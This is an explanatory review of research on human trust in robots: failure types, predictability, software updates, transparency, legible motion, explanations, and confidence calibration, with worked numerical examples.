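| Early | 125 | 11 (8.8%) |
| In the middle | 181 | 17 (9.4%) |
| Late | 94 | 11 (11.7%) |

People switched most often when the drop came in the middle, and about nine in ten switches had nothing to do with a warning. Among switches that did follow a warning, people took longest to leave the autonomous mode when the drop came early. But an earlier analysis of the same experiment found that they took twice as long after a drop in the middle as after an early one. The two analyses may have counted different switches, and there were only 11 warned switches after early drops, so a designer shouldn't depend on either result.

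Among people who switched after a warning, those who had heard more warnings trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when things keep going wrong, people cannot tell the robot's errors from their own and settle for the easier way of driving. A simpler explanation is that the robot made its staged errors in autonomous mode, so people who used that mode more would have heard more warnings.

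In a second experiment, reported in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. Early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but the loss did not show up in ratings collected afterwards. Trust was also slow to follow changes in the robot. The 2011 meta-analysis relied almost entirely on ratings collected afterwards, so it could easily have missed effects like these.

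The 2013 experiment also found that feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of how much they trusted it. A designer who judged such feedback only by a trust questionnaire might conclude that it had no effect. Higher trust scores can also be misleading, since operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation around it, according to a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants.

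### Which failures people mind most

Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, used bets to measure trust in a robot. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, people bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. This rating became the score for perceived reliability, with a minus sign if they had bet on the coin, so scores ran from −5 to 5.

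About 30 people saw each version of the first video. In some versions the robot failed, in others it failed and then completed the task, and in one it succeeded straight away. The table gives the average change in score from before that video to after it.

| What the robot did first | The video ended there | It then binned the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
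| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded straight away | – | +1.31 |

Slips and freezing seem to have done more damage than picking up the wrong object, but the evidence for a difference between failure types is weak. The five averages in the middle column have standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9 points, so neighbouring rows could easily swap order if the study were repeated. A test across all five gave a p-value of 0.034, which rose to 0.068 after correction for the three planned tests, above the study's threshold of 0.05.

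If the order is right, people's reactions match the damage poorly. A robot that pushes the bottle around leaves it on the table, where someone can still throw it away. A robot that bins the thermos throws away something its owner wanted, yet 42% of viewers counted this as a success. Violette and colleagues suggest that people may have given the robot partial credit for reaching the right bin, or thought a thermos was similar enough to a bottle. Some people said the stapler video showed the robot was physically capable. Makers may therefore need to draw attention to smooth mistakes, since people notice clumsy ones anyway.

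Everyone then saw the robot succeed twice more. After that, 95% of people bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, though it had given no apology or explanation. People whose first video had ended in failure still averaged slightly lower than everyone else (3.88 versus 4.58). Other research found slower recovery. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes people who kept rating a robot's reliability lower after one error, even when it made no more errors.

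Two successes are weak evidence that a robot is reliable. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable it is can use Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. This gives 60% after one failure and two successes, compared with 80% after three successes. Both estimates are better than even odds, but in either case it would be hard to justify leaving the robot unsupervised around fragile objects.

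The experiment also differed from everyday life with a robot. A person secretly controlled the arm, viewers could not intervene, and the robot never failed again after the first video. People's reactions may also depend on the robot's task. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* found that trust rose more after a success and fell less after a failure when a robot delivered things than when it gathered information.

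### Why predictable failures are easier to work with

Two robots with the same 90% success rate can behave very differently. One might fail about one task in ten every day, while the other works perfectly for nine days and fails every task on the tenth. With ten tasks a day, both average one failure a day, but the standard deviation of the daily count is about 0.95 for the steady robot and 3 for the erratic one. The erratic robot could still be easier to live with. If sun glare causes all its bad days, the owner can close the curtains or leave the robot off when it's sunny.

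The owner therefore benefits more from predictable failures than from evenly spread ones. Suppose she has 100 items to put away. A breakage costs 20 euros, and checking on the robot as it handles an item costs 50 cents and always prevents a breakage.

| Robot | Owner's cheapest plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks all 20 glass items unless she steps in, and nothing else (80% success) | Check the glass items and leave the rest | €10 |
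| Breaks 10 items at random (90% success) | Check every item | €50 |
| Breaks 2 items at random (98% success) | Leave it alone and accept the breakages | €40 |

The robot with the lowest success rate is the cheapest to use, but only if the owner knows about the glass, because leaving it to the robot would cost her 400 euros. If putting an item away took 3 euros' worth of her time, the first robot would cost 60 euros and the 98% robot would be the better choice.

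Rare, scattered failures are also hard to learn from. The owner of the 98% robot sees about two breakages in every 100 items, too few to tell whether they have a common cause. She has little reason to keep watching between breakages, and a long run of success can make people complacent.

People's trust ratings show a similar preference for familiar failures. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot arm that placed four of the seven pieces. The arm failed once in each of three puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or didn't close its gripper enough to hold the piece and carried on without it. Some people saw the same failure three times, and others saw all three kinds.

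Both groups saw three failures in 24 placements, but trust and perceived intelligence fell less among people who saw the same failure each time. For perceived intelligence, the difference was greatest at the second failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues connect this to a theory that people react more strongly to unexpected events. Someone who has seen the gripper miss a piece twice can watch for it the third time. These results are ratings, so they don't show that people who saw the same failure each time made better decisions about when to step in. The failures also couldn't hurt anyone or damage anything.

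Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite research in which people came to trust imperfect machines as they learned to work with them. Professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they got better at anticipating its movements. Logistics workers trusted an AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections.

Trust can also recover without any improvement in performance. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of a bathing robot's reliability and competence fell when it began making errors, then rose almost to their original level while the errors continued. The cause is unclear. People may have learned which errors to expect, judged them harmless, or stopped minding them. The last would be concerning when a robot is washing someone.

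### What people carry over to a new robot or a new version

People rarely judge a robot only by its own record. In experiments that McKenna and colleagues include, people trusted an artificial teammate more after good past experience than after bad (an effect of 0.32), and more when it had a good reputation (0.50). According to Hancock and colleagues, military robots have sometimes stayed in their boxes because they had a bad reputation before they arrived. Similarly, an owner whose last robot dropped plates may give a better one little chance to prove itself.

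Appearance can strengthen this carry-over. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) varied the shapes, sounds and movements of a series of simulated robots because they had found, while preparing the experiment, that people might not treat each robot as new if they all looked and behaved alike. A software update creates the opposite situation, because it can change how a robot behaves without changing its appearance.

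The experiment is a useful parallel to an update. Twenty students in virtual reality watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins with an accuracy of 25%, 50% or 75%. They pressed a button when they thought they understood how accurate it was, after which its accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change, and once more when they felt sure of the new level. Furuya and colleagues found that people made these judgments before they had seen enough to be confident in them.

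Reliably distinguishing 50% accuracy from 75% takes about 58 trials at each level. The arm took four seconds per object, so a student would have needed to watch it for nearly four minutes at each level. An owner at home has less evidence to judge by. If an update cut a robot's success rate from 95% to 85%, the robot would still have about a 20% chance of completing its next ten tasks without a failure.

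An improvement can cause trouble if it changes which tasks the robot fails at. Suppose a robot breaks all 10 glasses in a load of 100 items but handles everything else. Its owner has learned this and puts the glasses away herself, so nothing breaks. An update then teaches the robot to handle glasses, but it now grips mugs differently and breaks 5 of them. Its success rate on the full load has risen from 90% to 95%, but because the owner still puts only the glasses away herself, she now has five breakages instead of none. The inertia that Desai and colleagues observed suggests her trust could take a while to adjust.

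### Designing for consistency

A manufacturer can often make a robot more consistent by offering fewer tasks. If a robot passes 198 of 200 tests with mugs, 195 of 200 with plates and 150 of 200 with glasses, its overall success rate is 90.5%. Without the glasses, it is 98.3%. The robot has not improved and now does less, but its owner has far fewer surprises. For this to work, the robot has to recognise a glass and refuse to pick it up. The restriction should also follow a boundary people can see, because an owner can remember "no glass" more easily than a rule about how much light a surface reflects.

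It makes sense to start a robot on the tasks it performs most reliably, because early failures reduce trust and, according to research that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, the first failure usually reduces it the most. But starting with easy tasks can make people expect too much of the robot on harder ones, so each new kind of task needs its own period of supervision.

Updates should reach a small group of homes first. If an update introduces a fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks, a single robot doing 30 tasks a day would take about a month on average to reveal it. Robots in 100 homes would do 3,000 tasks a day, and the fault would have about a 95% chance of appearing on the first day. The trial works only if someone notices and reports the fault, and if the homes differ enough to include the conditions that cause it. The maker also needs a way to restore the old version.

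Before releasing an update, the maker should run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. If the old version passes 180 of 200 tasks and the new one passes 190, the update may have fixed 14 tasks and broken 4. Those 4 deserve the most attention because owners have learned to leave them to the robot. The maker can repair them, block them for now, or tell owners to watch them again.

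A robot's performance record applies to the software it was running at the time. Suppose a robot has closed the freezer door 300 times without a mistake. After an update that affects how the robot moves or sees, the owner should go back to checking the door unless the maker can show that this part of its behaviour hasn't changed.

Some failures will remain, and when nothing has broken, the robot can try again. In the experiment by Violette and colleagues, a failure followed by success in the same video was statistically indistinguishable from immediate success. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite another experiment in which robots restored more trust by correcting their mistakes unprompted than by waiting for permission or doing nothing. If a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a second attempt raises its success rate to 99%. But a second attempt often fails for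 the same reason as the first, so the robot should change something, such as its grip or camera angle.

The owner should be able to see these retries. A robot that needs two attempts at every cup may be about to start dropping them, and a record that counts only the final result would hide this. The maker can report first-attempt success separately from eventual success. The number of retries should also be limited. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* found that people became less willing to give a robot more work after as few as two errors. It recommends that after repeated errors the robot start verifying its work, ask a person to confirm the next step or switch to a safer way of doing the task.

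## Showing what the robot is doing and why

Even a robot with a good record will sometimes fail, and its owner can prepare for a failure only if she can tell what the robot is about to do. A transparent robot can show her through a screen, speech, a light or the movement of its arm. Transparency can help people catch a robot's mistakes, but it can also raise their trust without telling them anything useful.

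### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what a robot can show into three levels. The model, known as SAT, borrows from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of how people keep track of a changing situation, in which they notice its elements, work out what these mean together, and project what will happen next. In SAT, level 1 is the robot's current state, goal and proposed action. Level 2 is its reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, with the chance of success and any uncertainty about the forecast.

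A home robot that is putting a vase away could cover all three levels in one message:

| Level | Part of the message | What the owner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Moving the blue vase to the lower shelf." | Stop the robot if she meant the green vase |
| 2 | "The upper shelf is full." | Take the empty box off the upper shelf |
| 3 | "About a 1 in 10 chance of dropping it, because the back of the shelf is dark." | Stay and watch, or turn on a light |

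The stated 10% is well above the 2.5% break-even point for the 200-euro vase, so the owner should watch, as long as the robot's estimate is reasonably accurate.

The owner doesn't always need all three parts. Chen and colleagues point out that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and the likely result. For example, if the vase is already tilting, the robot can tell her about the upper shelf later.

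Pictures can show much of this information. Chen and colleagues describe a control screen for unmanned vehicles that draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes the line solid once the operator confirms it. In another design, the vehicles that would arrive soonest have the largest icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the job. An operator can see at a glance, for example, that the software passed over the nearest vehicle because that vehicle lacks the right equipment.

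Uncertainty is harder to show. Chen and colleagues found no clearly best way to display it, though they think people generally compare pictures more easily than numbers. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same change written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. People also take more risks when a choice is about avoiding losses, so Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. But for someone deciding whether to watch a robot near a vase, the chance that the vase will break is more useful.

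Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency. If the information reveals that a robot is unreliable, trust should fall.

### Motion as a signal

People also read a robot's intentions from the way it moves. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects from a robot whose goal she knows, and legible if it quickly reveals a goal she doesn't know. Pagliarani and colleagues define the two as follows:

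Predictability = (1/N) × log p(ξ | g\*, s)

Legibility at time t: ℓ(t) = p(g\* | ξ up to t, s)

Overall legibility = ∫ w(t) ℓ(t) dt / ∫ w(t) dt

Here ξ is the robot's path, N is the number of steps in it, g\* is the robot's actual goal and s is the context. The probabilities p come from a model of human expectations. Predictability measures how likely the whole path seems to someone who knows the goal, while legibility measures how likely the actual goal seems to someone who has watched the path so far. The weight w(t) shrinks over time, so recognizing the goal early counts for more.

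Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot reaches for the left one. An observer has these expectations about the first half of the reach:

| First half of the reach | If the robot is going for the left cup | If it is going for the right cup |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 70% | 70% |
| Swing to the left | 28% | 2% |
| Swing to the right | 2% | 28% |

If the hand starts straight ahead, the observer still gives each cup a 50% chance. If it swings to the left, she can be 93% sure of the left cup (28/30). In the second half, the hand reaches the left cup, and either path leaves her certain. If the first half has twice the weight of the second, legibility is (2 × 0.50 + 1)/3 = 0.67 for the direct path and (2 × 0.93 + 1)/3 = 0.96 for the swing.

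The ranking reverses for predictability. With two steps, the direct path scores ½ log 0.70 = −0.18 and the swing scores ½ log 0.28 = −0.64, where values nearer zero mean a better match with expectations. The swing reveals the goal sooner but is a stranger way to reach for a cup. An owner who has just told the robot which cup to fetch might find the swing puzzling, while a guest whose hand is near the right cup would welcome the early signal.

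The conflict disappears if the cups are at opposite ends of the table, because the natural path to one would make no sense as a path to the other. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) use Bayes' rule in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* to show that the most predictable path is also the most legible when that path would be very unlikely if the robot had any other goal.

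Legible motion can also reveal that a robot has misunderstood what someone wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms that people with motor impairments steer with a joystick while software guesses what they are reaching for. If a tissue and a cup lie in similar directions, a direct movement doesn't show which one the software has picked. As a result, users steer needlessly after a correct guess and notice a wrong one late.

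Their program compares how likely each small movement would be if the user wanted the guessed object with how likely it would be if the user wanted the most easily confused alternative. The movement's score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods. In the two-cup example, the score would be log(70/70) = 0 for the direct start and log(28/2) = 2.6 for the swing. The robot balances this score against progress towards the object. It also takes more control as it gets closer and its confidence rises, and it takes over completely when the user lets go of the joystick. Liu and colleagues tested the method with 20 people in a simulation and 15 using a real arm. Users understood the robot's guesses better and put less effort into steering than with ordinary assistance. Some of that steering had been under-reliance, since the robot could have finished the job alone.

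People who meet a robot in a corridor usually need to know which side it will pass on, not where it is going. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway while a robot came the other way. When the robot's motion signalled its passing side instead of its destination, people moved more smoothly, thought the robot was more competent and found the encounters less demanding. This worked best when the robot updated its choice of side as the person moved.

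People in corridors are often looking at their phones. Goyal and colleagues model an observer's belief in the robot's true intent, g\*, as

P(g\*) = exp(−C(g\*)/λ) / Σ exp(−C(g)/λ)

where C(g) measures how poorly the motion fits intent g, the sum runs over all possible intents, and λ represents inattention. Suppose a swerve fits passing on the right better than passing on the left by two units of C. An attentive walker (λ = 1) would be 88% sure that the robot will pass on the right, but a distracted one (λ = 4) would be only 62% sure. In a second study with another 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, although their ratings didn't consistently reflect the benefit.

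Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to show what they are doing and why mainly through motion, with lights, sounds and displays clearing up whatever ambiguity remains. They also want a robot to move more predictably as its uncertainty grows, and to give way or ask when its movement can't make its intention clear.

### What explanations did for people working with a faulty robot

Motion can show where a robot is going but rarely why. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested whether explanations worded like speech help people decide when to believe a robot. They recruited 160 people online and analysed data from the 140 who provided complete responses. Each person went on three simulated missions with a robot scout, searching eight buildings in a town each time. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The person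 then chose whether to use protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

The experiment used six versions of the robot, each working with 18 to 31 people. Three versions were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. In each set of three, one version gave only its verdict, one added its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and one added what its chemical-weapons sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

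| | Verdict only | With confidence | With observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty robot** | | | |
| Missions completed | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Recommendations followed | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| **Perfect robot** | | | |
| Missions completed | 77% | 95% | 92% |
| Recommendations followed | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |

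Both kinds of explanation greatly improved the results with the faulty robot, though the difference in how often people followed its recommendations was not statistically significant. With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference on any measure.

When given an explanation, people trusted a robot with a broken camera almost as much as one that never made a mistake. At first sight, their questionnaire ratings look poorly matched to how reliable each robot was.

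Their decisions look much better. The faulty robot was wrong 16.7% of the time, so a perfect judge would have followed 83.3% of its recommendations. People who got explanations followed 85% and 82%, and they also seem to have chosen the right ones to follow. The published averages allow a rough estimate. Following bad advice counts as following but not as a correct decision, while overruling it counts as correct but not as following. The share of all recommendations that were wrong and that people followed anyway is therefore

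(recommendations followed − correct decisions + robot's error rate) / 2

For the robot that gave only a verdict, this is (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7)/2 = 9.5%, or 57% of the robot's mistakes. The same calculation for the other versions gives:

| Faulty robot | Over-reliance: wrong recommendations followed | Under-reliance: right recommendations overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57% | 22% |
| With confidence | 28% | 4% |
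| With observations | 34% | 9% |

Explanations appear to have reduced both errors, though little of this shows in the overall rate of agreement. The figures are approximate because people who died in the simulation searched the town again and may have encountered a different mix of buildings.

The explanations worked because they helped people spot individual mistakes. When the camera missed a gunman, its reading often conflicted with those of the other sensors, and the robot's confidence dropped. Someone could learn to ignore any verdict below 75% confidence, or to put on the gear whenever the camera detected nothing but the microphone picked up unfriendly voices. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the extra information made it more useful. This is a reasonable defence of the high ratings, since a robot deserves more trust if people get some warning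 of its mistakes.

It is only a partial defence, though, because the trust scale measured trust in the robot's ability, and the camera was just as broken with explanations as without. If that trust carried over to a job that depended on the camera alone, people would have no conflicting reading to help them notice the fault. So the experiment shows good calibration in deciding when to follow the robot, but not in judging its ability.

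### When reliability outweighed transparency

A later U.S. Army study found much less benefit from explaining more. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) had people watch a simulated squad of soldiers and a small ground robot cross a training course while looking out for targets. The soldiers always reacted correctly, but the robot sometimes misread a situation and did the wrong thing. Each person watched robots that differed in reliability and in how much they explained.

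Reliability affected people's trust in the robot and their impressions of it. Neither reliability nor transparency affected how well people spotted targets, how hard they found the work or how well they understood what was happening. According to the U.S. Army, people who had seen the robot make an error also remained less sure of their judgments about its reliability. Further explanation raised trust in one situation, when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

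The study didn't include a robot that explained nothing, so its result is weak evidence that explanations hardly matter. Every version stated its actions, its reasons for them and the expected outcome, and the more transparent version added the logic behind its decisions. By the SAT model, even the less transparent robot covered all three levels to some extent. The result is better evidence that explanations bring diminishing returns.

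The two experiments also gave people different jobs. People working with the scout received each explanation just before a life-or-death choice about one building. The people watching the squad robot rated it but made no choices that depended on it, so no explanation could have improved their decisions. Designers can apply both results by fixing the robot's common errors first, then showing information that could change what the user does next.

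### Workload and delay

Transparency gives people more to read, and Chen and colleagues expected it to increase workload, though they thought software could offset some of the increase by doing calculations for the user. Studies of the squad robot's displays haven't found this increase so far. Like Wright and colleagues, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016) found no difference in workload between displays with different SAT levels in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*. But Wright's team used icons that people could take in at a glance, so their result is weak evidence about a robot that talks at length while someone is cooking. Mazzola and colleagues warn that wordy explanations from language models can disrupt an interaction, especially in a group.

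Extra detail can also fail to help. Chen and colleagues describe an air traffic control experiment in which colours and symbols showing uncertainty improved people's judgments, but adding projected flight paths did not make those judgments significantly more accurate. According to *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), researchers still don't know which level of transparency is best, or when more of it starts to get in the way.

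Explanations also delay the work if the robot has to wait for someone to take them in. A robot that does 30 tasks a day and spends eight seconds explaining each one takes up four minutes of its owner's attention a day, or about 24 hours a year. That would be worthwhile if it prevented a fire, but annoying if the robot were only sorting socks. Legible motion also takes extra time, since the swing towards the left cup is longer than the direct path.

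### Explanations that persuade without informing

More seriously, an explanation can raise trust without improving understanding. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested this with software for optimisation tasks, not with robots. People saw the software's output with and without an explanation, which came as a picture, a set of rules or ordinary language. All three formats raised their overall trust scores and their ratings of the system's reliability and competence, but not their ratings of how understandable and predictable it was.

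People can also overestimate how well they understand a robot. In the scout experiment, people who heard only a confidence figure from the faulty robot rated their understanding of its decision-making at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those who heard only a verdict. But a figure such as 78% doesn't explain how the robot decides. People can use it to judge whether to put on protective gear, but not to work out that the camera needs repair. Wang and colleagues found the high ratings concerning, and they acknowledge that they never tested whether people's claimed understanding was real. They could simply have asked people which sensor was broken.

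According to research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who receive long written explanations from an AI system tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their facts or logic. Mazzola and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of a robot's behaviour may contain invented details or fail to reflect the robot's actual reasoning. For example, a robot could turn away from the upper shelf because of a sensor fault, and a language model could give the plausible but false explanation that the shelf was full.

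The scout's explanations avoided this risk because they came from the same numbers as its decisions. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes how the software kept a probability for each danger it could not observe directly and used those probabilities to choose a verdict. It then inserted them into prepared sentences, such as one giving a 33% probability of injury without protective gear. This method is harder to apply to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions straight into movements, because the network may contain no separate number for "the shelf is full".

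A maker can still test whether a robot's stated reason is the real one by changing the condition it refers to. If the robot says it avoids the upper shelf because the shelf is full, emptying the shelf should change its behaviour. If the robot keeps avoiding the shelf, the explanation was wrong. The maker should repeat the test many times, since the robot might have used the upper shelf on the next attempt even if it had stayed full.

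Recent studies of robots that explain themselves with language models mostly measure how people feel about the explanations. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people compared three styles of explanation for a robot's route around obstacles and preferred the one that balanced detail with clarity. They rated it as more complete than one of the alternatives (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also rated the robot as more dependable, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.134 after correction). Even clear differences in these ratings would show only that people liked the explanation. The review *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that robots' explanations sometimes fail to improve either understanding or decisions.

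### When to explain

People mostly want explanations when a robot surprises them. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 people about written scenarios with a kitchen robot. In their main example, a user asks the robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it opens the dishwasher before picking up the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If one person had a 50% chance of wanting one, someone a point more surprised would have a 77% chance. The 95% interval for that multiplier runs from 1.9 to 5.6, and it may be too narrow because the 120 answers came from only 33 people.

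The survey also compared six kinds of explanation:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered for the decision | 4.38 |
| Those circumstances plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| A long account of what the robot took to be true | 3.88 |
| A long account of what it intended to do | 3.34 |
| The overall goal only | 1.59 |
| The action only | 1.53 |

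In the dishwasher example, the most useful information would be a short statement that the robot can't open the door with its hands full. Level 1 information covers the robot's action and goal. People in the scenarios already knew what the robot was doing and what they had asked it to do. An owner in another room would not know what the robot was doing, so level 1's low ratings are no reason to leave it out of a phone app.

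Wang, Calandra and Klös turned the findings into a rule a robot can follow. For each action, the software keeps a list of the actions a particular user would expect next. If the robot is about to do something that isn't on the list, it explains, then adds that action to the list. It would explain opening the dishwasher on the first day and do it silently on the second. A guest would have a separate list, so the robot would explain the action to them too.

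This rule suits puzzling behaviour better than dangerous behaviour. A robot that picks up a cracked glass in the usual order does nothing unexpected, so the rule doesn't prompt an explanation. The user may also miss a one-time explanation if they are out of the room when the robot gives it. It would make sense to add an action to the list only after the user has acknowledged the explanation, and never to add risky actions.

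An experiment with a rescue team supports having robots explain departures from the plan without being asked. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) had people work in the video game Minecraft with a remote robot, secretly played by a person. The robot explained every departure from the plan, explained only when asked, or never explained. In a fourth version, it explained only when asked, but people first had some indirect training in asking. Trained people communicated more than those whose robot explained automatically, but their teams did no better. Teams performed best, and shared the best understanding of the situation, when the robot volunteered a moderate amount of explanation. Even the "always explain" version covered only departures from the plan, so the experiment is not evidence for commenting on every routine step.

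Volunteering help can raise trust for other reasons too. In the pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, people solved puzzles with a robot that either offered help when they seemed to struggle or mostly waited for questions. They put more trust in the robot that offered help, but their accuracy on the tasks did not differ reliably. That robot also sympathised with people and encouraged them, so its manner may explain the extra trust.

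Detailed explanations are better given on request. The robot can volunteer one sentence about the dishwasher and keep the sensor readings for a technician or a curious owner. Mazzola and colleagues similarly recommend simple explanations for everyday users and fuller ones for developers. But a robot should report its mistakes without being asked, because people have no reason to ask about a mistake they haven't noticed.

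A robot should explain itself every time if the person must make a new decision each time and a wrong one would have serious consequences. The scout's reports on the buildings meet both conditions, and so would a care robot's warning before it lifts a patient. If a robot's reports almost never change what people do, it can save them for unusual cases.

*Adjust for Trust* proposes low trust as another trigger for explanations. The idea is that doubtful people will examine an explanation more critically, so it should reduce under-reliance more than it increases over-reliance. A home robot would need some way to detect low trust, such as noticing that its owner keeps taking over, and to tell whether her doubts are justified. If she watches the robot closely because it dropped a vase yesterday, a persuasive explanation could lead her to give up a sensible precaution.

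## Estimating when the robot is about to fail

If a robot reports a 1 in 10 chance of dropping a vase, the figure helps its owner only if about one in ten such attempts ends in a drop. The simulated scout's software already calculated such probabilities, but vision-language-action models aren't usually trained to predict whether their movements will work. Researchers have to extract a prediction from numbers the model computes for other purposes, or train a second, much smaller program to make one. Some methods estimate the chance of success before the robot moves. Others raise an alarm during the task, and a few also try to identify what is going wrong.

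### Confidence calibration

Confidence calibration is how closely a robot's stated probability of success matches how often it succeeds. Suppose a robot announces 90% confidence before each of 100 tasks and completes 70 of them. It was overconfident by 20 percentage points, and its owner saw three times as many failures as she expected. If watching a task costs her 50 cents and prevents a failure that would cost 4 euros, watching is worthwhile when the failure rate is above 12.5%. She would leave the robot unwatched if she trusted the 10% failure rate it implied, even though its actual rate of 30% justifies watching.

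Most robots announce different figures for different tasks, so testers need a measure that covers all of them. Expected calibration error (ECE), which Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply to robots, sorts the attempts into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |success rateₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of attempts in group m and N is the total. If the same robot also announced 60% before another 100 tasks and completed 60 of them, its ECE would be ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

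A robot can have a perfect ECE and still be no help in deciding which tasks to watch. Both robots below complete 80 of 100 tasks:

| What the robot announces | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% before every task | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 95% before 80 tasks (76 succeed) and 20% before the other 20 (4 succeed) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure had a lower stated confidence than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the second robot's owner watches only the 20 doubtful tasks, they will be there for 16 of the 20 failures.

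This happens in real tests too. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own estimator with one that always gave the average success rate. The constant estimate had the lower ECE (0.017 versus 0.062), but its AUROC was 0.500, compared with 0.876 for the *VLAConf* estimator. A maker who advertises a low calibration error should therefore also publish a measure such as AUROC.

### When to ask for help

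Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced the use of conformal prediction to decide when a language-driven robot should ask for help, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their main example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and gives its confidence in each. Those figures may be badly calibrated, so conformal prediction uses the model's past mistakes to determine how many of the options the robot should consider.

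The maker starts with calibration tasks for which a person has marked the right option. Each task gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in that option, so a high score means the model gave the right answer little credit. Suppose nine tasks produce these scores, in order:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.65, 0.90

Next, the maker chooses a target, such as keeping the right option at least 80% of the time. With n calibration tasks, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × target, rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65. On a new task, the robot keeps every option with a model confidence of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise.

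| Instruction | Confidence in plastic bowl | Confidence in metal bowl | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.90 | 0.05 | Plastic | Acts |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.50 | 0.40 | Both | Asks which one |
| "Sort out lunch" | 0.30 | 0.20 | Neither | Asks what to do |

If the new task comes from the same source as the nine calibration tasks, its score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions in the combined order. The cut-off keeps the right option in eight of those positions, so if the person also answers correctly whenever the robot asks, the robot ends up with the right plan at least 80% of the time.

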